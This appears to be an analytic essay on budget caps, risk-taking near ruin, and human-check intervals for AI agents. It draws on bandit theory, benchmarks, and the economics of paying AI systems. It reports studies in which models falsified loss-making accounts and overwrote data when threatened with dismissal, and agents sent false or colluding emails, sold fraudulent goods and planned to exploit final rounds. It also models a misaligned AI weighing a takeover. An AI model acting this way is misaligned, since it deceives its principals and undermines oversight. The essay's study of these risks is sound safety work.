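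These limits are easier to enforce than a cap on model use because the seller states the price before the sale. The network can compare the exact amount with what is left, so nobody has to estimate a worst case or hold money in reserve. But the two kinds of spending are starting to overlap. In March 2026, Visa announced card payments for agents that buy computing power and calls to other software (Visa, 2026). An agent with such a card can buy itself more computing power, so an operator who wants to cap total spending has to count card spending and the model bill together.

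## How an agent behaves when its budget can run out

So far, the cap has been an external limit that doesn't change how the agent works. An agent that knows about its cap may plan around it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies such an agent using a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, the payoffs are also added to a budget, and the agent must stop permanently once the budget reaches zero.

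### The survival-bandit model

The agent plays for at most $T$ rounds. In each round it picks an action, which leads to an outcome $Y$ with a reward $R(Y)$ that may be negative. Its budget then becomes

$$b_t=b_{t-1}+\max\left(-b_{t-1},\,R(Y)\right).$$

The maximum stops the budget from going below zero. If an agent with 10 left causes a loss of 100, its budget falls to 0 and not to −90. The person or firm it works for, called the principal, may still have to pay the other 90. From the agent's side, the reward is clipped:

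$$\tilde R(Y,b)=\max\left(-b,\,R(Y)\right)\quad\text{for } b>0,$$

and zero once the budget is gone. The agent simply maximises the expected value of its total reward over the remaining rounds. If it plays as well as possible, a budget of $b$ in round $t$ is worth

$$v_t(b)=\mathrm{E}\big(\tilde R(Y,b)\big)+\sum_{b'>0}\Pr(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b').$$

The expected clipped reward is the limited-liability term. It encourages the agent to take risks, because the agent can lose no more than its budget. The sum is the survival term. It runs only over positive budgets because a bankrupt agent earns nothing more, which encourages the agent to be cautious.

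Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove when each term determines the agent's choice. Their Lemma 1 shows that when the budget is above some threshold, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. The threshold falls as the end approaches, and a budget that could cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round is always large enough.

Theorems 1 and 2 cover small budgets with a long time to go. Under Theorem 1, the agent takes the action most likely to get it through the next round if that action's survival advantage is large enough. The required advantage shrinks as the horizon grows, because the agent has more future reward to lose. Theorem 2 gives a similar condition for surviving all the way to the end.

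Theorem 3 covers small budgets near the end. The agent then picks the action with the best upside, however bad its other outcomes are. In the last round, an agent with almost nothing left always does this because it has no later rounds to protect.

When the payoff is flat below zero and increases above it, a wide spread of outcomes raises the average payoff. An agent that maximizes only that average will therefore behave this way without a built-in preference for risk.

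### Gambling with the principal's losses

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant's budget is its user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The conversation ends if the budget reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, very detailed one.

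| Action | Possible outcomes | Expected reward | Clipped, with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The principal would want the moderate answer. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10 whichever answer it gives. The moderate answer is then worth $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$ to it and the extreme answer $0.95\times10-0.05\times10=9$, so it gives the extreme answer. In the 5 percent of cases where that goes wrong, the principal bears the remaining 90 of the loss. With one round left, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

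The assistant becomes more cautious when the horizon is long. Suppose the budget is 20 and 100 rounds remain, worth roughly 7 each. A 5 percent chance of ending the conversation reduces the assistant's expected future reward by about 35. Asking one question gives up only 7.5 in this round and raises the budget to 21, where a moderate answer can no longer end the conversation. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the assistant stops giving the extreme answer once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. It then asks questions to build up its budget before it risks an answer, which is more cautious than a principal without this constraint would choose to be.

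A heavier penalty on the bad outcome does not discourage the gamble, because the agent's reward is clipped at −10. If the principal changes the penalty from −100 to −1,000, the clipped reward is still −10 and the extreme answer is still worth 9.

A bonus for a different action can work. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that reward shaping, or adjusting the rewards attached to outcomes, can rule out a bad outcome if some other action shares no possible outcome with the action that risks it. The principal can then raise the rewards of that other action until the agent prefers it. Here a bonus on "satisfied" would not help, because it would raise the value of the extreme answer more than that of the moderate one. Asking for detail leads only to "neutral", so a bonus of more than 8 on "neutral" makes the agent ask for detail instead of gambling.

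This is a bad result for the principal, who gets a question worth 1 instead of an answer worth 7. The principal could instead tip the choice towards the moderate answer by giving the assistant a small reward when a user is mildly dissatisfied, since only that answer can have this effect, though few principals would want to train an assistant that way. The paper treats the bonus as the only solution in the example.

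A simpler fix, where possible, is to keep counting losses after the conversation ends. If the assistant's score included losses of more than 40 beyond its budget, the moderate answer would again score better.

### Bold play

Limited liability can give an agent a reason to gamble near ruin. A fixed target can too, even when the agent bears every loss in full.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the classic case, in which a gambler wants to reach a goal and each bet wins the amount staked with probability $w$ or loses it. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts their result that if $w$ is below one half, the gambler has the best chance of reaching the goal by betting $\min\{f,\,1-f\}$ every time, where $f$ is the current fortune as a share of the goal. Under this strategy, called bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal in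 one win if that is less.

Suppose the gambler has $25, needs $100 and wins 40 percent of bets. Bold play stakes $25 and then, after a win, $50. Both bets must succeed, so the chance is $0.4\times0.4=16$ percent. With $1 stakes, the standard formula for a gambler's ruin gives

$$\frac{1.5^{25}-1}{1.5^{100}-1}\approx 6\times10^{-14},$$

or about 6 in 100 trillion. Every dollar staked loses 20 cents on average. The bold gambler stakes $45 on average before the game ends, while the timid one stakes about $125 and almost certainly loses everything to the odds.

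An agent that maximised expected value would refuse these bets, because its losses would come out of its own $25. The gambler accepts them because he cares only about reaching the target, just as an agent following Roy's rule switches to the riskier option when the floor is high. An instruction such as "recover the loss by Friday" therefore gives an agent a reason to gamble, even if its operator has made it liable for every dollar it loses.

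Limiting the size of each bet weakens that strategy. With stakes of at most $5, the best possible chance of reaching $100 falls to about 0.2 percent. But the limit doesn't protect the $25, so someone who wants to keep the money has to stop the betting or drop the target.

### What language models do near ruin

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a small gamble. Each model starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The game stops if the money runs out. With three rounds, if nobody collects any debt, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of $6.88 and starting with silver gives $6.50. If someone must cover the debt, the strategy that begins with gold averages $1.25, while choosing silver three times guarantees $4. With ten rounds, silver is the better first choice even for an agent that never pays its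 debts.

All three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) opened the three-round game with gold when prompted to think as long as they needed, and with silver when prompted to answer fast. Two models without extended reasoning also chose silver. With ten rounds, all five models chose silver.

The pattern fits the theory, but the test was small and the paper doesn't present it as statistical evidence. The models' calculations are also less consistent than their choices. Gemini's calculation for three rounds stopped its losses at zero, while its calculation for ten rounds subtracted the full $10 but still reached the right answer.

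A much larger experiment found gambling that the theory doesn't explain. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and a slot machine on which players lose an average of 10 cents per dollar staked. The models could lose only their own balance, so stopping at once had the highest expected value. With a fixed stake of $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1 percent of its games. When the models chose stakes between $5 and $100, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5 to 72 percent, depending on the model.

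The larger stakes were only part of the reason. Three of the models played again under matched limits, always staking the maximum in one group of games and choosing any stake up to it in the other. They went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the limit. In a further test, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it picked one stake and kept it, and in 85 percent when it could pick a new stake every round. With a fixed stake it usually quit after the first loss, so being able to change the stake seems to have led to more bankruptcies largely because the model kept playing.

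In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit goal also raised bankruptcies, from about 19 to 36 percent, and moved their choices towards the most variable gamble. This resembles bold play, but a bold player stops on reaching the goal, while the models given this prompt raised theirs during about half of the games. On the slot machine, GPT-4o-mini spread its money over 17 to 20 rounds of moderate bets even when it could stake $70 at once, whereas bold play would have used a few large bets.

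Pressure can also lead an agent to misreport. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare a company's annual accounts and told them that consecutive losses would mean their dismissal. Each model did the job five times. Every report was accurate in the two profitable years, but in the three loss-making years that followed, 7, 10 and then 14 of the 20 reports each year showed false profits. In many of these cases the model also overwrote the original data. The prompt also hinted that nobody might be watching. Because the study compares profitable years with loss-making ones, it can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of having losses to report.

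### Agents that run a business

Agents have more ways to fail in longer simulations, and most of the recorded failures don't look like calculated gambles. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each did five runs of a simulated year, starting each run with ¥100,000 and operating up to four shops in an online marketplace. A run ended in bankruptcy after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn bank account. Of the 90 runs, 17 were overdrawn at some point and 10 went bankrupt. The agents had often bought stock they couldn't sell, or spent money weeks before the revenue arrived. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent had enough revenue in its shop account to cover the gap but had not withdrawn it.

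*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put 11 models in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months. Fewer than one in five trials lasted to the end, while both human professionals who tried the task survived. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99 percent of months and let the company fail, whereas Theorem 3 would suggest desperate moves as the cash ran out.

The simulations do show a trade-off between avoiding bankruptcy and earning more. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models each run a software start-up three times, for 500 days with $1 million. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Three models never went bankrupt, but none of them finished a run with more than $365,346. The three highest earners, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, each went bankrupt at least once.

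Roy's rule with a floor at bankruptcy would favour one of the three models that survived. Expected value favours Fable 5, whose best run of $12.6 million brings its average above $4 million even if its other two runs are worth nothing. But three runs are weak evidence about the chance of ruin, because a model that fails half the time would still survive all three one time in eight. Fan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with more runs. The three models that always kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh, while the two biggest earners had the lowest average reserves of the models that stayed solvent.

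Evidence on misconduct near ruin is mixed. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending businesses, each starting with $500. About 12.6 percent of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. Falling revenue had no detectable effect on this rate. Low stock raised the odds of misconduct by 58 percent, but the effect was weaker and no longer statistically clear when other models judged the emails. Misconduct also became less common as the year went on, although an endgame effect would have made it more common.

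One reason for the gap between theory and practice is that many agents take little account of their budgets. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per task whether its limit was 30 or 100. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents that could check their budgets at any time left more than half of their money for model calls unspent. Agents that perform well also don't reliably judge how much budget they have left. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between the two abilities.

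This may not last, because developers have good reasons to train agents to plan around a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) shows that agents trained with feedback on their total and remaining budget succeed more often within it. An agent that plans well is closer to the rational agent of the theorems, including in its last rounds. Hiding the cap would remove the incentive to gamble, but also the information the agent needs to use its budget sensibly.

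### Where to put the cut-off

If the agent can see its cap, the operator can stop it while the remaining budget can still cover its next mistake. In the assistant example, that means ending the conversation when the budget falls to 50 instead of 0. Any assistant still running therefore has more than 50 to lose, so the moderate answer is the better choice even in the last round.

The reserve works only if it counts in the agent's score. If scoring stops at the cut-off, the agent will gamble near the cut-off instead of near zero. For example, an assistant with a budget of 60 would again have only 10 at stake. An operator who doesn't know the odds can set the reserve to the worst loss that a single action could cause. Reserving the worst-case cost before each call already does this for token bills. Losses outside the bill, such as deleted data or a bad contract, are harder to cover, and the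 operator may have to limit what one action can do before any reserve is large enough.

An agent's training or planning objective should therefore count losses beyond its cap in full. The agent cannot pay those losses, so the money has to come from somewhere else, such as a deposit. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), seller agents built on GPT-4o could earn $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product or $6 by passing off a poor one as good. When sellers could back their claims with an $8 deposit, which they forfeited if a buyer proved the claim false, a cheat who was caught lost $2 overall. Fraudulent sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, and the sellers' total profits rose by about a third. When the prompt described a price war, however, fraud was about as common with the deposit as without it.

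The length of the job also matters. In the same market without deposits, every seller, when asked, said it planned to exploit the final rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon over which the agent plans, and estimate that the less the safer action improves the agent's chance of survival, the more rounds must be added. An operator could lengthen the horizon by scoring a weekly job on the following month's results, or by renewing the budget before it runs out. But renewal has to depend on good conduct, because an agent that expects a refill after every loss has even less reason to avoid losses.

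When an agent chooses its own stakes, as in trading or buying advertisements, the slot-machine results favour a rule about what it may do after a loss, because a lower maximum bet did not close the gap between fixed and free stakes. The operator could keep the stake constant for the whole job, or require a person's approval before the agent commits more money to recover its losses.

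## How long an agent may work without a human check

Requiring a person's approval takes the reviewer's time and delays the agent, so an operator who limits unsupervised action has to decide how many steps or hours the agent may work between human checks.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Suppose, as an illustration, that every step carries a probability $p=0.001$ of an irreversible failure, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The agent gets through $n$ steps with probability $(1-p)^n$. An operator who accepts at most a 5 percent chance of failure needs

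$$1-(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\le\frac{\ln 0.95}{\ln 0.999}=51.3 ,$$

so the cap is 51 steps. The calculation makes no use of what a step earns or what a failure costs.

Expected value depends on both the gain from each step and the loss from a failure. Suppose each step earns $g=\$2$ and has a probability $p=0.001$ of a failure that costs $L$ and ends the run. Each step the agent reaches is then worth $g-pL$ on average, regardless of how many steps came before. This is a gain of $1 if a failure costs $1,000 and a loss of $1 if it costs $3,000. A company that maximises expected value will let the agent run indefinitely in the first case and never start it in the second. Its choice changes at $L=g/p$, or $2,000. The same all-or-nothing pattern can arise when the gain is economic growth and the loss falls on a whole society.

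Adding up the steps gives the value of a run with a cap of $n$:

$$V(n)=\left(\frac{g}{p}-L\right)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

The square bracket is the probability of failure, so the expected value is proportional to the risk. If $L$ is $1,000, an uncapped run has an expected value of $1,000 and is certain to end in failure. A run of 51 steps has an expected value of about $50. Limiting the risk of failure to 5 percent therefore reduces the expected value by 95 percent.

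Arzac's price on a shortfall adds to $L$, so the best cap is still zero or infinity, except at the one price where all caps are equally good. Expected value gives a cap between these extremes only if something changes during the run. For example, if the risk per step grows as the agent's history gets longer, the agent should stop when the risk reaches 0.2 percent, where the expected loss equals the $2 gain.

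A human check resets the step count only if it makes the following steps safer. If the reviewer only confirms that nothing has gone wrong yet, the next 51 steps carry another 5 percent risk. After ten stretches of 51 steps, the chance of at least one failure is 40 percent.

### Errors that a check can stop

Many errors do damage gradually until someone notices them. An agent might misread a currency field, for instance, and enter the wrong price in every order. Suppose an error arises with probability $p=0.001$ per step and costs $h=\$4$ a step until the next check, and a check costs $k=\$10$. If checks come every $n$ steps, an error lasts about $n/2$ steps on average. As long as errors are rare, the cost per step is

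$$C(n)=\frac{k}{n}+\frac{p\,h\,n}{2}.$$

The first term falls as $n$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{2k}{ph}}=\sqrt{\frac{20}{0.004}}\approx 71 .$$

At this interval, checks and errors together cost 28.3 cents a step. Checking every 51 steps, which keeps the chance of an error between checks below 5 percent, costs 29.8 cents a step, only 1.5 cents more. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by only about a quarter.

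When $p$ is below about 0.0005, the 5 percent safety-first limit is looser than the expected-value limit, because it doesn't account for how long an error goes on. At a $p$ of 0.0001, for example, the safety-first limit allows 512 steps between checks, but expected loss is lowest at 224.

Reviewers also miss errors. If checks come every $n$ steps and each catches an existing error with probability $q$, the error lasts $n(1/q-1/2)$ steps on average. A reviewer who catches half of the existing errors at each check should therefore check every 41 steps instead of every 71.

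Automated checks are cheaper, and at 10 cents each the best interval between checks would be 7 steps. But OpenAI has said that monitoring can take about 20 percent of the computing power used by the work it monitors, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

### Constraints in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard model, the constrained Markov decision process. Each action brings a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and the developer looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that will

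$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{E}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{E}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big)\le d .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the limit on expected cumulative cost. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted total is the probability of failure. The constraint then becomes $\Pr(\text{failure})\le\delta$, which is Telser's rule applied to a sequence of actions. A third option is to limit CVaR, the average cost in the worst cases. The problem then loses its linear structure, so developers need specialised algorithms.

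Many training methods replace the limit with a penalty. The agent maximises $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the limited quantity, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when $c$ is above the limit and lowers it when $c is below. In the irreversible example, such an algorithm would alternate between running the agent without a cap and not starting it at all. Eitan Altman proved that the best policy under such constraints may have to be random. One random policy is to run the agent without a cap one time in twenty and otherwise not start it. This has a 5 percent chance of failure and is worth $50 on average, practically the same as the 51-step cap.

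The choice of constraint matters most when policies have the same expected cost but different tails. Take three illustrative policies:

| Damage per run | Expected cost | Chance of more than $1,000 | CVaR, worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 every time | $50 | 0% | $50 |
| $5,000 in 1% of runs | $50 | 1% | $1,000 |
| $50,000 in 0.1% of runs | $50 | 0.1% | $1,000 |

A $50 limit on expected cost allows all three policies. A limit of 0.5 percent on the chance of losing more than $1,000 excludes the second policy but allows the third, whose worst loss is ten times as large. A CVaR limit of $500 excludes both the second and the third. But CVaR at 5 percent cannot distinguish between them, because the worst 5 percent of runs contain all of the damage in each case. To tell them apart, the operator would have to average over a much smaller share of runs, such as the worst 0.1 percent.

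An expected-cost limit can also permit a short burst of unsafe actions within a run. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tests a filter that limits every action separately. If the budget for a run of $T$ steps is $B$ and the agent has used $C_t$ of it, the limit on the next action is roughly

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}.$$

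The filter lowers this limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic and replaces any action that exceeds it with a safer one. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reduction was largest on a racetrack, from 0.0863 to 0.0032, and smallest at an intersection, from 0.0450 to 0.0073. The minimum distance between cars shrank in all four tasks, so the filter did not work simply by keeping them further apart.

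Tomashevskiy compared a driving policy trained without any safety constraint with the same policy plus the filter. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a per-action limit over no limit. It did not test the filter against a limit on expected cost, failure probability or CVaR.

The formula also has a weakness near the end of a run, because unused budget carries over. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may use 0.1. If the agent has used nothing by the last step, the last action may use the full 10, unless traffic conditions lower the limit. A fixed ceiling on every action would prevent this.

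### Low regret and the worst case

Researchers often judge a learning agent by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best policy chosen with full knowledge. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks to zero. Ho (2026) proves in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* that an agent can meet this condition and still have an unbounded worst case.

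The proof concerns a controller that tries to keep a number $x$ close to zero:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the controller's correction and $w_t$ is a disturbance no larger than 1. The controller knows only that the constant $a$ lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. An adversary picks $a$ and the disturbances to do the most harm. Ho shows that $1+\Delta$ is the smallest limit on the size of $x$ that any controller can guarantee.

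Suppose we add deliberate pushes to that controller at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with sizes that grow without limit, and count a mistake whenever the size of $x$ is more than slightly above 1. A controller that knew $a$ would make no mistakes. Each push after the first causes at most three mistakes, so a million steps contain fewer than 60, plus a fixed number from the early steps. The average mistake rate goes to zero, even though the size of $x$ has no upper bound.

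Ho proves the same thing when the loss at each step is the size of $x$, so the result doesn't arise only because counting mistakes ignores their size. In this case, the pushes and the regret both grow with the square root of time.

The safest controller can also have high regret. Suppose $\Delta=4$, the true $a$ is 1, and a single disturbance moves $x$ to 0.2. The controller estimates $a$ as the midpoint of the possible range, which is 0, so it makes no correction. $x$ then stays at 0.2 forever, because the deviation is too small to show that the estimate is wrong. A controller that knew $a$ would have a deviation of 0.2 for only one step, so this controller's regret grows with every step after that. Even so, its $x$ can never exceed 5 in size, whatever the adversary does.

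A regret bound alone does not limit how bad the worst moment can be. The controller with the growing pushes shows this, although it is contrived, since its first big push already reveals $a$ almost exactly and the later ones serve no purpose. An operator who wants to check an agent less often because its average error is falling needs separate evidence about its largest errors.

### Time horizons

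The best-known measurements of how much work agents can do unaided come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long human experts take on more than a hundred software tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In general, for a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, the horizon is the solution to

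$$\text{maximise } \ell\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr(\text{failure on a task of length } \ell)\le\alpha .$$

This has the form of Kataoka's rule, with task length in place of the floor.

METR researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), introduced the measure when the best models had a 50 percent horizon of around 50 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures from METR's May 2026 report, which covers February and March. The best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours at 80 percent (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR judged that companies' unreleased models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more at 50 percent and 3 to 4 hours at 80 percent.

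According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a time horizon of 4 hours at 80 percent success. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and METR (2026) notes that relatively few of those tasks are still too hard for the newest models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

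The gap between the two horizons shows how much the tolerated failure rate matters. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of task length, as in the 51-step example, a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of 3.9 hours and a 95 percent horizon of 53 minutes. The measured 80 percent horizon is only 1.5 hours. A logistic curve, the kind METR fits, through the two public figures would put the 95 percent horizon at about 9 minutes, though this is a rough extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

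One reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a task belongs to may therefore matter more to an operator than knowing its length.

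The horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which makes a 95 percent horizon of about 9 minutes especially difficult to estimate precisely. Metavert adds that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had been scored as successes.

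Using a horizon as a cap has two further problems. First, it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task would take a person, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. An agent with a 1.5-hour horizon that runs unchecked for 1.5 hours may therefore attempt work that would take a person much longer. Second, failing a test task does no damage outside the test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". Horizons are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would do something irreversible.

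### Unaided work in practice

Success rates are lower on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarised in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. A single time limit for all tasks would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

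Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. These estimates differ from METR's figures partly because METR's experts were new to each task, while a company's own staff know the work and finish it sooner.

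These figures measure task length, not how long an agent runs before someone intervenes. The closest evidence is from Irtafax, which reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months of 2026 needed at least one intervention. If interventions came at a steady rate, this would mean at least one for every 6 to 12 hours of human-equivalent work, depending on the tasks' length. The count excludes failed tasks, which may have needed more help.

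### Thousands of runs

A 5 percent limit on the risk of failure per run allows an average of 50 failures in 1,000 runs. At that limit, the chance that 100 independent runs all succeed is only 0.6 percent. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 independent runs at 5 percent, the operator would have to limit the risk of each run to about 0.005 percent. A single step with a risk of 0.001 (0.1 percent) exceeds that. If each run has 51 steps, the risk per step would have to fall to about one in a million.

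According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. With an illustrative 5 percent risk of failure per run, the chance of at least one failure is 19 percent for four independent agents and 56 percent for 16. The agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours a day checking them would have about ten minutes for each hour of their work.

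Agents built on the same model may also fail together, like the 200 jobs with a shared fault. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one of the 16 fails stays at 5 percent, but if one fails, they all do.

The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are correlated. An operator can therefore set one limit on total risk for all the agents and count each step's risk toward it, much as the reservation method counts every call against a budget. With a limit of 5 percent and a risk of 0.1 percent per step, the agents can take 50 steps in total, one fewer than if failures were independent. They can take more if the operator can identify the steps that could do irreversible harm, count only those, and have a person approve the riskiest beforehand.

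## Making the AI itself less eager for resources

A cap limits an AI system's resources from outside. Developers could instead give the system an objective under which it wants few resources. If the system doesn't count the resources it uses, a safety-first objective gives it no reason to stop acquiring them once it reaches the required floor, even though reaching a floor seems to take fewer resources than maximising.

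### Modest targets and unlimited means

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent has to deliver a working program, and that every $100 of testing cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. Its chance of success is 99 percent after $200 and 99.9 percent after $300. Under Roy's rule, with a working program as the floor, the agent goes on testing for as long as it can get money, because every extra dollar lowers the shortfall probability a little. An agent that subtracts its spending $r$ from the expected value of a $1,000 program maximises

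$$1000\left(1-10^{-r/100}\right)-r ,$$

and stops at $136, with a 4.3 percent chance of failure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, the AI can't be completely certain it counted correctly, so it has a reason to build more sensors and computers to check. Asking for exactly a million doesn't help, because the AI could still have miscounted.

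A satisficing agent, in the economist Herbert Simon's term, accepts any option that is good enough. If good enough means a 99 percent chance of success, the agent may stop after spending $200. But it may also accept a plan that spends $20 million, because the rule doesn't penalise spending. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that a satisficer could also reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. Telser's and Kataoka's rules don't limit spending either. Once the shortfall probability is within the limit, an agent following Telser's rule uses further resources to raise the mean, and one following Kataoka's uses them to raise the floor.

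A better instruction is to spend as little as possible while keeping a 99 percent chance of success, which in the example means spending exactly $200. Its weakness is that the agent now gains by using resources that don't count as spending, such as a colleague's idle computers.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, accepts that AIs will probably want resources and tries to make that desire easy to satisfy. It proposes training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over their own wealth $w$, in dollars:

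$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}.$$

This is the exponential utility function from the two-cap example with 1 added. Utility can never exceed 1. With $\alpha=0.01$, the first $500 brings it to 0.993, and any amount beyond that adds less than 0.007. "Constant" means that the AI's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is. Adding the same wealth to every outcome multiplies the gap between each outcome's utility and 1 by the same factor, so the AI ranks its options the same way.

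The proposal is a safeguard in case an AI turns out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to take over, and the developers could pay it not to. Suppose it gives a takeover a 50 percent chance of success and expects to have nothing if it fails. The developers promise it $x$ dollars for cooperating, and it puts the chance that they will pay at 51 percent. However much a successful takeover brings, the attempt has an expected utility of at most 0.5. The AI therefore cooperates if

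$$0.51\left(1-e^{-0.01x}\right)>0.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad x>100\ln 51\approx 393.2 .$$

Forethought rounds this up to $394. This present value is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10 percent a year. An AI that maximised expected resources would accept no less than 98 percent of the universe (0.5 divided by 0.51).

More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability $p$ and a successful takeover with probability $s$, the payment has to exceed

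$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-s}.$$

Raising the AI's trust from 51 to 90 percent lowers the price from $394 to $81. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.000001 raises the price to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought considers this affordable because a day of superintelligent work would be worth much more. Developers could therefore miss their intended $\alpha$ by a factor of thousands and still reach a deal.

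### Too much risk aversion, and too much power

A very high $\alpha$ creates a different problem. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. At $\alpha=0.01$, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. But once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.072, $10 gives more than half the maximum utility, and the AI steals. As $\alpha$ rises further, the utility curve approaches a step just above zero, and the AI increasingly follows Roy's rule, minimising the chance of ending up with nothing. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, its choices approach those of an expected-value maximiser.

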